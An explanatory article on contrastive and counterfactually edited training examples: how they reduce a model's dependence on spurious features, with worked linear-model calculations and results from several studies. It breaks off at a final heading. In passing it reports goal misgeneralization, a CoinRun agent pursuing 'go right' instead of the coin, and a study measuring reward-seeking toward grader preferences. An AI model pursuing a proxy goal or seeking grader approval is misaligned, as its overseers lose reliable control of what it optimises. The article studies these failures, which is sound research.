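# How contrastive training examples shape what a model depends on and convey what its developer intends

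## What is a contrastive training example, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A contrastive training example, or contrastive pair, consists of two items in a machine learning model's training data that differ in one chosen way, and a signal for whether that difference should change the model's output. The items may be two inputs, such as two versions of a film review, or two answers to the same question. Developers use these pairs to influence which properties of an input a model relies on.

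An ordinary training example is a single input with its correct label or target answer, with no link to an edited version of that input. Such examples often don't determine which property of the input a model will depend on. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels, and the model can produce the right outputs by using a property its developer never had in mind.

### Two features that always agree

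Suppose a developer wants a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) to separate positive film reviews from negative ones, and starts with four reviews.

| Review | Reviewer's opinion | Genre of the film | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | praise | romance | positive |
| 2 | praise | romance | positive |
| 3 | complaint | horror | negative |
| 4 | complaint | horror | negative |

A classifier that relies on the reviewer's opinion gets all four examples right, and so does one that relies on genre. Adding a thousand more praised romances and panned horror films wouldn't change that. To see why, let *o* = 1 for praise and −1 for complaint, let *g* = 1 for romance and −1 for horror, and suppose the classifier answers "positive" when the score *ao* + *bg* is above zero. In every example *o* equals *g*, so the score is always (*a* + *b*)*o*, and only the sum of the two weights affects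 the answers. The weights *a* = 1, *b* = 0 classify every example correctly, as do *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and even *a* = −1, *b* = 2, where praise lowers the score.

*Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) found that simple classifiers trained on IMDb film reviews gave heavy weight to "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and to "horror" as a sign of a negative one.

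The developer lacks a review on which the two rules disagree, such as one by somebody who loved a horror film. A distinguishing example is a training item like this, where the feature the developer wants the model to use and a rival feature imply different outputs. This review's score is *a* − *b*, so the label "positive" now requires *a* to be larger than *b*.

Such a review may well turn up in a bigger collection. But it will also differ from the first four in length, author and vocabulary, and a rule based on any of those differences could also fit the labels. The developer can instead take review 3 and rewrite only its complaints as praise. The two versions then have opposite labels but differ only in the edited text, so no rule that uses only the unedited features can label both correctly.

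### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known illustration of the problem comes from CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and is rewarded only for collecting a single coin at the far right, with obstacles in between. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent, a program that learns by trial and reward, on automatically generated levels of this kind, then tested it on levels where the coin lay in a random place. The agent still jumped and dodged competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

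The reward was correct and came only from the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward in every training level, because the coin was always at the right end. The levels varied a good deal in layout and difficulty, but this didn't distinguish the two goals. The behaviour does change when some training levels have the coin elsewhere.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline that picked at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. Most of the agent's successes can therefore be explained by it bumping into coins on the way.

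"Go right" was only one of several goals the agent could have learned. During training the coin lay next to a wall, so "go to the wall" fitted the rewards just as well. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall the agent could pass through. The agent reached that wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right.

Moving the coin and opening the wall both measure *dependence*, which is how much a model's output changes when one feature of the input changes and the rest stays fixed. In the notation of the film reviews, a model *f* depends on genre to the extent that *f*(*o*, *g*) differs from *f*(*o*, −*g*). Accuracy doesn't measure dependence, since two classifiers can both score 100% on the table above while one depends entirely on opinion and the other entirely on genre.

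Langosco and colleagues also measured dependence inside their agent. Its critic estimates how much reward lies ahead, and they compared these estimates for images with and without a visible coin at different stages of a level. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage, even though every reward in training came from it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applies the same notion to much larger models, but measures dependence on a belief instead of a coin. It defines reward-seeking as the "causal sensitivity of behavior to beliefs about grader preferences", where a grader is whatever scores a model's outputs.

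### What makes a feature spurious

An *intended feature* is the property of the input that the developer wants to determine the output. A *spurious feature* correlates with the right output in the training data but should not determine it. The distinction is difficult to draw because statistics has no equivalent of "should".

Kaushik and colleagues argue that standard supervised learning uses whatever information a feature carries about the label, and that its concepts don't distinguish spurious associations from genuine ones. In the table, opinion and genre have identical statistics, so swapping their column headings would leave every correlation unchanged. New data won't necessarily help, because if people who review horror films really are harsher on average, genre will still predict the label in every new sample.

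One purely statistical approach is to rule out all simple correlations at once. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) discusses a proposal of this kind, which counts any correlation between a single input feature and the label as spurious. The drawback is that it treats all such correlations alike, so the word "captivating" in a film review is as suspect as "horror".

Kaushik and colleagues favour a causal definition instead. An association between a feature and a label is spurious if it arises from confounding, such as a common cause of both, and neither causes the other. The practical test is to change the feature and check whether the label still applies. If somebody rewrites a hostile review to be about a romance but keeps the hostility, the review is still negative, whereas if they replace the hostility with praise, it no longer is. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*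 (2022) expresses this test as two probabilities. A feature's *necessity* for a label, in a given context, is the probability that the label would change if the feature were absent. Its *sufficiency* is the probability that adding the feature would bring about the label, and its spuriousness is one minus that probability. Taken strictly, this definition makes nearly every word spurious, because context can change any word's effect ("not" can make a review positive or negative), so the paper treats features with low spuriousness as acceptable.

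The causal test is a real advance, but whether a correlation is a problem still depends partly on the developer's purpose. Tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the sky, so the correlation between them is causally spurious, but a program that only had to predict the tide could do fairly well using the brightness. Bell and Wang (2024) give this example in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, which surveys 287 papers on the subject. Only 12 relied on a causal definition. The most common objection, in 126 papers, was that a correlation would not generalise to unseen data. Other objections were that it was irrelevant to the task, that it could do harm, or that a human would not use it.

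These complaints can all apply to one model but call for different remedies. Bell and Wang describe a classifier meant to find pneumonia in chest X-rays that had instead learned to detect a metal token, which technicians place on the patient in a slightly different position at each hospital. A developer who worries about generalisation will want images from more hospitals, but one who wants the model to reason as a physician does may be dissatisfied even if the classifier works at all of them.

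Sometimes the task itself doesn't determine which feature a model should depend on. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. They report that it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the developer meant the colour or the shape, and neither the training data nor any causal analysis of the reward can settle it. Someone has to decide what the label was for, and a contrastive pair is a way to put that decision into the data.

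### Three kinds of pair

In a *flipping pair*, a small edit changes the correct output, so the model must attend to what the editor changed. For example, one review in Kaushik and colleagues' dataset describes "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gives three stars out of ten. The edited version is still about a sports movie, but "worst" is now "wildest", the rating is eight stars, and the label is positive instead of negative.

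In an *invariance pair*, by contrast, the edit leaves the correct output unchanged, and the model must ignore it. For example, one prompt asks "What is the capital of Australia?" and the other adds the user's remark "I think it's Sydney". The correct answer to both is Canberra. The remark is a *cue*, text in a prompt that points to an answer without giving valid evidence for it.

Pairs can also consist of outputs. A *preference pair* is two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Two answers about the first Moon landing might be identical except that one dates it to July 1969 and the other to July 1968, and the developer marks the first as better. Developers often use such pairs to train a *reward model*, which scores answers, and then use its scores to guide the training of another model. A preference pair isolates a feature only if the answers are otherwise alike. If the correct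 answer is also longer and more polite, the pair doesn't show which of these features made it better, the same problem as in the table of film reviews.

Whether an edit makes an invariance pair or a flipping pair depends on what the developer wants the model to do. Changing the film in a hostile review from horror to romance makes an invariance pair if the developer wants the model to identify the reviewer's opinion, and a flipping pair if the developer wants it to sort reviews by genre.

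The word "contrastive" also describes a way of training embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers. The objective in *IdioLink* (2026) draws expressions with the same meaning together and separates mismatched ones, which is a different task from marking which feature of an input should decide an output. Other researchers use contrast pairs to locate a feature inside a model so that they can detect it or use it to steer the model. One of the contrasts in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) is between "she" and "he" in the same context.

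### From near misses to counterfactual data

Both flipping and invariance pairs appear in a program from 1970. Winston (1970), in *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, his doctoral thesis at MIT, developed a procedure for learning concepts from examples, and Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, describe how it learned the concept of an arch from four scenes of children's building blocks:

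1. The first scene was an arch, with two upright blocks and a third across the top. The program stored a description of it as a network of objects and relations.
2. In the second scene the two uprights touched. The teacher told the program that this was not an arch, and it marked contact between the uprights as forbidden.
3. The third scene lacked the support relations between the uprights and the top, and again was not an arch. The program marked support as required.
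4. In the fourth scene the top block was a wedge, and this one was still an arch. The program replaced "brick" in its description with "prism", the smallest class it knew that contained both bricks and wedges.

In a later lecture at MIT, Winston used the term *near miss* for a scene that is not an arch but whose description is almost the same as an arch's. Winston told the students that a visitor from Mars who saw a single arch would notice some features that might matter but would have "no idea what's really important", whereas each near miss shown after that taught one definite thing.

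The program could get so much from so few scenes because it already had a vocabulary of relations such as contact and support, and because its update procedure treated the difference between the two descriptions as the reason for the different verdict. Film reviews come with no such vocabulary. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, got round this by having a person highlight the phrases that justified each label. They then produced contrast documents by deleting one highlighted phrase at a time. A positive review without one of its compliments is not a negative review, so they could not simply reverse the label. They required the classifier to be less sure of the contrast document than of the original. With **x** for the word features of a positive review, **v** for those of its contrast document and **w**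 for the classifier's weights, the condition is

**w**·**x** − **w**·**v** ≥ *μ*,

where *μ* is the size of the gap they asked for (the classifier could violate the condition at a cost). At the largest training size accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. The highlighting roughly doubled the time per document for three of their four annotators, time they could have spent labelling further reviews.

Researchers studying gender bias separately began using edited copies of texts. As Kaushik and colleagues recount, Lu and co-authors in 2018 used a program to swap gendered words, changing "the doctor ran because he is late" to "the doctor ran because she is late", and combined the original and altered texts to get gender-balanced data. The program did not change first names, even where a name and a pronoun referred to the same person. In 2019, Maudslay and co-authors added pairs of names to the swaps,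 and Zmigrod and co-authors addressed languages such as Spanish and Hebrew, where changing one noun's gender requires changing the words that agree with it.

Also in 2019, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton hired crowd workers to edit film reviews rather than label them. A worker rewrote a negative review as a positive one, or the reverse, keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The result is *counterfactually augmented data*, a dataset enlarged with minimally edited copies of its items that carry a different correct label. The editors had no reason to change a word like "horror", so it appeared in both the positive and negative versions, and classifiers trained on originals and revisions together were less sensitive to genre.

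## How does a pair change which features a model learns to use?

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) uses a model simple enough to solve by hand to show why editing only the opinion in a review can also make a classifier rely less on genre.

### Two features and a least-squares fit

The label *y* is 1 or −1 with equal probability. An intended feature *r* and a spurious feature *s* both equal the label plus random noise:

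*r* = *y* + noise, *s* = *y* + noise.

Each noise term is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the two are independent. For film reviews, *r* could be how much praise the review contains and *s* how romantic the film is. This two-feature setup is the simplest case; Joshi and He allow any number of features, with other means and variances. The model's score is *ar* + *bs*, and a least-squares fit sets the weights *a* and *b* to minimise the average of (*y* − *ar* − *bs*)².

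Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives two equations, where E[ ] means the average over the training data:

*a* E[*r*²] + *b* E[*rs*] = E[*ry*]

*a* E[*rs*] + *b* E[*s*²] = E[*sy*]

The averages of *r*² and *s*² are both 2, because the label contributes 1 and the noise contributes 1. The products *rs*, *ry* and *sy* each average 1, because the label contributes 1 and the noise cancels out. The equations become 2*a* + *b* = 1 and *a* + 2*b* = 1, so both weights are 1/3. Nothing in the ordinary examples favors *r* over *s*, and adding more of them would only bring the fitted weights closer to 1/3.

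Now suppose an editor adds the second half of a flipping pair for every example. The editor subtracts 2*y* from *r*, which gives *r* the value it would have under the opposite label, then flips the label and leaves *s* unchanged.

| Average of | Originals | Edited copies | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r*² | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *s*² | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *r* × *s* | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| *r* × label | 1 | 1 | 1 |
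| *s* × label | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The equations are now 2*a* = 1 and 2*b* = 0, so the weights are (1/2, 0). The spurious feature's weight is now zero, although nobody edited that feature or needed to know about it. Each romantic film with a positive label now also appears with a negative one, and the two labels cancel.

On data like the originals, the second model is less accurate than the first (84% versus 92%), because *s* carries information about the label in that data. But if the relation between *s* and the label reverses, the first model's accuracy drops to 50%, while the second's stays at 84%.

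Invariance pairs can produce the same weights. If the editor reverses *s* instead and keeps the label, the averages of *rs* and of *s* × label are again zero, and the fit is again (1/2, 0). With several spurious features, however, an invariance pair removes the model's reliance only on the one the editor changed, so somebody has to think of each, whereas a flipping pair removes reliance on every feature the editor left alone. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) derives a related result for reward models trained on edited answers. If the edits leave the spurious attributes unchanged and some further assumptions hold, its bound on the model's error does not grow with the number of those attributes.

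### Editing only part of the intended feature

The weakness of flipping pairs follows from the same equations, because the fit treats everything the editor left alone as spurious, including features that should matter. Joshi and He give an example from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence describes a lady with two children who are eating a pizza, and the second, "The two children near the lady are eating something", follows from it. An editor can make the second sentence no longer follow by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". But if every editor changes the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels, and a simple classifier learns to ignore it.

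If the intended feature in the linear model has two parts, *r*₁ and *r*₂, that both follow the label, and the edit changes only *r*₁, then the average of *r*₂ × label is zero, as it was for *s*. The model therefore gives *r*₂ no weight.

Joshi and He prove that this can be worse than not editing at all. They fix the squared means of the two parts to add up to 1, and call a model's error the average squared difference between its score and that of an ideal model, which uses all of the intended feature and nothing else. They measure it on test data where *s* is pure noise. Let *m* be the squared mean of the edited part, so that *m* = 1 means the editor changed the whole intended feature. The model trained without edits has an error of 1/6. Joshi and He calculate the error after partial editing as

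1/2 + *m*/(1 + *m*) − *m*,

which is larger than 1/6 whenever *m* is below about 0.767.

That threshold is wrong, though the proposition survives. The last term comes from multiplying the ideal score by the partly edited model's score, and the proof in the paper's appendix treats *r*₁ and *r*₂ as uncorrelated at that step. They are independent only once the label is known. Both follow the label, so they are correlated in the test data as a whole, and the last term should be 2*m*/(1 + *m*). The error is then

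1/2 − *m*/(1 + *m*) = (1 − *m*)/(2(1 + *m*)),

and it exceeds 1/6 only when *m* is below 0.5. At *m* = 0.6, for example, the printed formula gives 0.275, which would make partial editing worse than none, but the correct error is 0.125, which makes it better.

The threshold also depends on the test data. If the relation between *s* and the label reverses instead of disappearing, the error of the model trained without edits rises to 7/18, while the partly edited model's error stays the same because it ignores *s*. Partial editing is then worse only when *m* is below 1/8. So incomplete edits do the most harm when the spurious feature is not very misleading. Joshi and He also found signs of this problem in two crowdsourced datasets.

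### Adding noise to the edited and unedited words

In Joshi and He's model, the label produces the features, as when a reviewer's opinion shapes what they write. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) also analyses the opposite case, where the features produce the label, as when an annotator reads a text and decides how to classify it. In this second case, a hidden common cause affects both the intended and the unintended feature, but the label depends only on the intended one.

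If every coefficient and variance in this second model is 1, least squares gives the intended feature a weight of 1 and the spurious feature a weight of 0, because the intended feature already accounts for the spurious feature's correlation with the label. Adding measurement noise with variance 1 to the intended feature changes the weights to 3/5 and 1/5, because the spurious feature now provides information about the intended feature that the noisy measurement lacks. Adding the same amount of noise to the spurious feature as well moves the weights to 5/8 and 1/8, back towards the intended feature.

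Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents the text of a review imperfectly, and that this has an effect similar to measurement noise, even though the words themselves are recorded exactly. If so, a model may rely on genre partly because genre is easier to pick up than opinion.

The analysis led to a testable prediction. If the words that editors change correspond to the intended feature, then replacing those words with random ones should make a model rely more on spurious features and do worse on reviews from other sources. Replacing the unedited words should make it do relatively better on those reviews. They tested this by training classifiers on about 1,700 of the original IMDb reviews, replacing a growing share of one group of words or the other. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, with none or all of a group replaced, for a support vector machine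 (SVM), a simple classifier that here used word frequencies, and for BERT, a pretrained language model.

| Model and words replaced | Original IMDb reviews | Rewritten IMDb reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, none | 87.8 | 51.8 | 79.9 |
| SVM, edited words | 76.7 | 17.1 | 51.5 |
| SVM, unedited words | 78.0 | 74.3 | 81.4 |
| BERT, none | 87.4 | 82.2 | 83.7 |
| BERT, edited words | 69.0 | 31.8 | 52.3 |
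| BERT, unedited words | 71.3 | 81.0 | 70.1 |

The SVM behaved as predicted. Both replacements lowered its accuracy by about ten points on IMDb, but on Yelp one brought it close to chance and the other improved it slightly. When trained without the edited words, the SVM scored 17.1% on the rewritten reviews, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, because it had learned from the remaining text, which comes with the opposite label in those reviews.

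BERT fits the prediction less well. Its accuracy on Yelp fell whether the edited or the unedited words were replaced, though it fell much less when the unedited words were replaced. Replacing only a tenth of the unedited words raised accuracy to 85.4%. Most words in a film review are unedited, so replacing all of them destroys far more text than replacing the edited ones, which may explain some of the drop.

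When Kaushik and colleagues instead let an automatic method choose the important words, based on which words a network attended to, replacing the chosen words had nearly the same effect as replacing the others. The SVM's accuracy on Yelp fell to 75.9% with the chosen words replaced and to 74.4% with the others replaced. So the human edits identified something that the automatic method missed. But this experiment did not train models on pairs, and used the edits only to sort words into two groups. It therefore supports the claim that editors change the right words, but provides less evidence about what a model learns from the pairs themselves.

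### Invariance without pairs, and why causal direction matters

For invariance pairs, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a precise statement of the goal. Let *Z* be an attribute that should not influence the prediction, such as genre, and let *X*(*z*) be the text that would have existed if *Z* had been *z* and everything else had stayed the same. A model *f* is *counterfactually invariant* to *Z* if

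*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′))

for all values *z* and *z*′ (apart from cases with probability zero). The two texts form an invariance pair, so the definition says that the model's dependence on *Z* is zero.

Such pairs are often hard to make. For example, it is difficult to change the sentiment of a whole document without changing anything else. Veitch and colleagues therefore work out what invariance implies about ordinary data in which *Z* is recorded, and penalize the model during training for violating it. The right penalty depends on the causal structure of the data.

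Suppose the model predicts a film's star rating from a review, and *Z* is the film's genre. The reviewer's rating shapes the text. If fans of romantic comedies rate all films more generously, a model that ignores genre will still give romantic comedies higher scores on average, because their ratings are higher. Its predictions should match across genres only among reviews with the same rating, so the right penalty, called the conditional penalty, compares predictions within each rating.

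Now suppose the model predicts whether shoppers will vote a product review helpful, and *Z* is whether the review is favourable. Here the text comes first and influences the votes. Suppose also that books attract both more favourable reviews and more generous voters. A model that ignores sentiment should now give favourable and unfavourable reviews the same spread of scores overall, so the right penalty, called marginal, compares the two groups as wholes. Comparing them among reviews voted helpful would be a mistake. Favourable reviews are more often of books, whose readers vote generously, so a favourable review can reach that group with a less useful text. (If the association comes from how somebody selected the data, and not from a common cause, the conditional penalty can be the right one here too.)

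The wrong penalty can leave a model dependent on the spurious feature. In the first linear model, the label produces the features, and the ideal weights are (1/2, 0). The ideal score is correlated with *s* because both follow the label. If training requires the score to be uncorrelated with *s* across all examples, the best remaining weights are (1/3, −1/6). The model then uses the intended feature less and still depends on the spurious one, now in the opposite direction. If training requires this only among examples with the same label, the weights are (1/2, 0), the same as with the pairs.

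Veitch and colleagues saw similar failures when they trained BERT on Amazon reviews. In one experiment, they marked common words such as "the" in a way that correlated with the review score, then swapped the markings to see whether predictions changed. With the conditional penalty, which was the right one, the swap changed the predicted label in 1.4% of cases. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and accuracy fell sharply. In another experiment, the model predicted whether a product was tagged as clothing, and the marginal penalty made it *more* sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives.

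Even with the right penalty, a model's predictions can still depend on *Z*. A classifier could answer "positive" for romance reviews with an even number of words and for horror reviews with an odd number. About half its answers would be positive for either genre, whatever the rating, so both penalties would be practically zero. Yet changing only the genre would flip every answer. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of such independence conditions limits how often a prediction would change. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), which applies this kind of penalty to reward models with answer length as *Z*, also notes that independence is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. A few invariance pairs would reveal the odd-and-even classifier's dependence on genre, because its answer would differ within each pair.

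Full invariance can also be too strict a requirement. An enthusiastic customer may write a longer, more detailed review, which really is more helpful. A model that is invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore the extra detail, even if it would be useful in every setting.

### Training on the link between the two items

The least-squares fit ignored which copy belonged to which original. It depends only on averages, so shuffling the dataset would not change it. Standard training on counterfactually augmented data also treats the two versions of a review as separate examples, whereas training on preference pairs compares the two answers directly. Two methods use the link between an original and its copy by adding a term to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises.

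*Gradient supervision* comes from Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*. A model's gradient with respect to its input is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the output fastest. Take a negative review, represented as a list of numbers **x**, and its positive rewrite **x**′. The difference **x**′ − **x** is a direction that should raise the output, so the method adds the loss

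1 − cos(**g**, **x**′ − **x**),

where **g** is the gradient at **x** and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The loss is zero when they coincide.

In the linear model, the gradient is the two weights, and the difference between the two items is (2, 0). Weights of (1/3, 1/3) point 45 degrees away from that difference and have a loss of 0.29, while weights of (1/2, 0) have a loss of zero. One pair is therefore enough to show which direction is right, whereas just adding the copies to the dataset works by cancelling correlations across many examples. Using this loss adds two backward passes through the network for each training batch.

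Teney and colleagues tested gradient supervision on the film reviews of Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton. A simple network trained only on the originals classified 55.3% of the rewritten reviews correctly. Adding rewritten reviews to its training data raised this to 88.7%, and gradient supervision raised it to 91.2%. On Yelp reviews, gradient supervision raised accuracy from 87.4% to 88.8%. Its benefit depended on correct pairing, since accuracy on the rewritten reviews fell to 52.0%, close to chance, when the researchers paired reviews at random. Most of the improvement, though, came from adding the rewritten reviews to the training data.

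Gradient supervision does not solve the problem of partial editing, and in principle should make it worse. If the editor changed only *r*₁, the two items have the same *r*₂, so the loss explicitly discourages the model from depending on *r*₂.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, set out to fix this. They first show that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has the same bias as least squares. Raising the weight on an edited feature helps with both members of a pair, while raising the weight on an unedited feature helps with one and hurts with the other. Their method keeps the two members in the same training batch and adds a contrastive loss, of the kind that developers use to train embedding models. For an item *i* and another item *p* with the same label, the loss is

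−log [ e^(*s*ᵢₚ/*τ*) / (e^(*s*ᵢₚ/*τ*) + Σₙ e^(*s*ᵢₙ/*τ*)) ],

averaged over all such *p*. Here *s*ᵢₚ is the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of *i* and *p*, the sum runs over every item *n* in the batch with a different label, and *τ* is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Minimising it draws items with the same label together and pushes the others apart. The total is a weighted average of this and cross-entropy.

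The items that the loss pushes away from *i* include its edited copy, which differs only in the edited words, and unrelated reviews, which differ in many other ways. The unrelated reviews give the model a reason to keep using features that the editors didn't touch, but the loss doesn't distinguish the intended features from the others. If romance and praise still go together among the unrelated reviews, genre can regain some weight along with the unedited parts of the opinion. A larger batch shifts the balance toward the unrelated reviews because it contains more of them for each edited copy. Qiu and colleagues found that accuracy first rose with batch size and then levelled off or fell slightly.

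They also tested the two ingredients separately. The table shows the average accuracy (%) of BERT and T5, another pretrained language model, on datasets from different sources than the training data.

| Training on the same pairs | BERT, sentiment | BERT, inference | T5, inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, cross-entropy only | 86.3 | 52.7 | 63.7 |
| Same batch, cross-entropy only | 86.6 | 53.5 | 63.2 |
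| Shuffled, with contrastive loss | 87.2 | 54.2 | 64.1 |
| Same batch, with contrastive loss | 87.7 | 55.6 | 65.0 |

Putting the members of a pair in the same batch made little difference by itself, and it slightly lowered T5's accuracy on inference. The contrastive loss helped in each case, and combining the two worked best, but the total gain over just adding the edited items was between one and three points. Gradient supervision was less consistent in the same study. Compared with plain training on pairs, it raised BERT's accuracy on sentiment from 86.3% to 86.6% but lowered T5's from 88.1% to 86.2%.

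## How are pairs made, and what makes a pair good?

The calculations in the previous section assume that every edited copy is labeled correctly. This requires that the correct output change in a flipping pair and stay the same in an invariance pair, that nothing else change, and that the text remain coherent. Suppose an editor has to make this negative review positive: "The plot crawls and the jokes fall flat. I checked my watch twice."

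| Edited copy, with the label "positive" | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The plot races and the jokes land. I never checked my watch. | A good edit |
| The plot crawls a bit and the jokes are nothing special. I checked my watch twice. | Still negative, so the label is wrong |
| What a ride! The plot races, every joke lands, and the cast, the score and the costumes are a joy! I never once checked my watch! | Positive, but also longer and more excitable |

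If editors often write copies like the third, length and exclamation marks will predict the positive label, and the pairs will have created a new spurious feature.

The two-feature linear model gives an idea of how much different faults matter. Perfect flipping pairs gave the intended feature a weight of 1/2 and the spurious feature a weight of zero. If 40% of the edited copies share one fault, the same equations give these weights:

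| Fault in 40% of the copies | Intended feature | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| The text doesn't change, but the label does | 0.31 | −0.06 |
| The spurious feature changes along with the intended one | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Only the spurious feature changes | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| (No edited copies at all) | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A classifier's answers depend only on the ratio of the two weights, so edits that fail to flip the label do limited harm here. Editing the wrong feature does much more harm. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) gives the example of a beer review labeled for smell. If the editor leaves the praise for the smell and rewrites the praise for the taste, the edited copy teaches a classifier to judge smell by taste. For reviews that cover several aspects of a product, *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) therefore counts an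 edit as valid only if it flips the sentiment toward the target aspect and leaves the sentiment toward all the others unchanged.

### Human editors

Kaushik and colleagues hired their editors on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They left out the longest fifth of the IMDb reviews and drew 2,500 from the rest, half of them positive. Two workers revised each review, with instructions that matched the three requirements above. Over four weeks the researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, because the sentiment hadn't changed or the text was spam. They approved neither revision for 60 reviews, and kept one revision, chosen at random, for each of the others.

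The researchers also collected edits for natural language inference, where workers rewrote one sentence of a pair and left the other unchanged. Three different workers then judged whether the new label was right, and the researchers settled any disagreements. They kept an item only if it had valid revisions of both sentences, so they discarded about 9% of the data.

In pilot studies, revising a review took about five minutes and revising a sentence took about four. The researchers paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, and the whole study cost $10,778.

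Since two people revised each review, the researchers could measure how far editors agreed on which words to change. Of the positions that at least one editor changed, both changed only 25.5%. If both editors changed the same number of words, each changed about four in ten of the words the other did. Agreement was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens (words or punctuation marks) and 16.2% for the longest ones.

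Some of this disagreement is superficial, because inserting the same adjective one word earlier counts as an edit in a different position. But the editors also used different methods. Some replaced adjectives or changed the star rating. One wrote that the world of Atlantis was "supposed to be" fantastic, and another made praise sarcastic by putting "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks.

So there is usually no single set of words that carries a reviewer's opinion, and any one revision shows only one way to reverse it. This makes partial editing a more serious problem. One editor left in place words that another replaced, and training on the version that kept those words treats them as irrelevant. Keeping both revisions of each review, which the researchers had already paid for, would have reduced the problem.

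Minimal edits also repeat most of the original text. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) reports about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences in 8,300 inference examples from this collection, most of them edited copies, compared with about 60,200 in the same number of ordinary examples.

Experts can write the edits instead. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues had researchers in the field write "contrast sets", mainly as tests. Huang and colleagues report that this took one to three minutes per example for most datasets, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand. Crowd workers would need about 83 hours to edit a thousand film reviews at five minutes each, but many of the experts' items were shorter, and experts cost more per hour.

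### Edits by rule

A program that swaps words takes very little compute, but it doesn't account for a word's role in its sentence. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from a method that replaces opinion words with their antonyms. One reviewer wrote "Unfortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast to play it", then added that they couldn't wait to buy the game for another console. Changing "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately" leaves this positive review positive. Another reviewer, who hated a film of *Wuthering Heights*, found it "amazing they had the guts" to use the title. The program changed "amazing" to "unimpressive", which makes the sentence awkward but no more positive.

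Rules work well for making pairs when the feature has its own sentence. In one experiment in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) varied a user's opinion of a maths solution by replacing or removing a final sentence such as "I think this solution is correct", so every edit was exact. Developers can make prompts with added cues in the same way.

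### Retrieve, then edit

Language models can edit more flexibly than rules, but they tend to repeat a few tricks. Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) designed *CORE* to get more varied edits by supplying the model with words from real reviews. For film reviews it works as follows:

1. The researchers train a retriever, a program that searches a collection of texts, on Kaushik and colleagues' human-edited reviews. The training rewards it for matching a review with its edited version and penalises it for matching a review with a paraphrase. It therefore looks for text on a similar subject with the opposite sentiment.
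2. For each sentence that expresses an opinion, the retriever searches about eight million sentences from other reviews. Given a complaint about a "just plain boring sequel", one of its results was "The most delightful trailer ever".
3. A filter removes punctuation and words such as "the" and "and" from the results, which leaves a list of keywords.
4. The language model GPT-3 receives the review, the keywords, the instructions that the crowd workers had followed and four worked examples, and writes the edited review.

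One review warned readers off unless they enjoyed "such a low class torture". GPT-3 changed this phrase to "high class torture" without the keywords and to "high class production" with them. On inference items, GPT-3 alone used negation 1,400 times, compared with 691 times for CORE.

When Dixit and colleagues checked a sample of CORE's edits by hand, 41% of the film-review edits and 40% of the inference edits had the wrong label. Even so, a classifier trained with CORE's edits scored 90.8% on SST-2, another set of film reviews, compared with 88.2% for one trained with the human edits. It did worse on the human-edited IMDb reviews, at 86.4% against 88.5%. Dixit and colleagues attribute the SST-2 gain to the variety of CORE's edits. The linear model offers another reason. When 40% of edits in that model fail to flip the label, the weights mostly shrink and the spurious feature isn't restored.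 That holds only if the failed edits changed nothing else, which is unlikely for edits as large as CORE's.

### The case for larger edits

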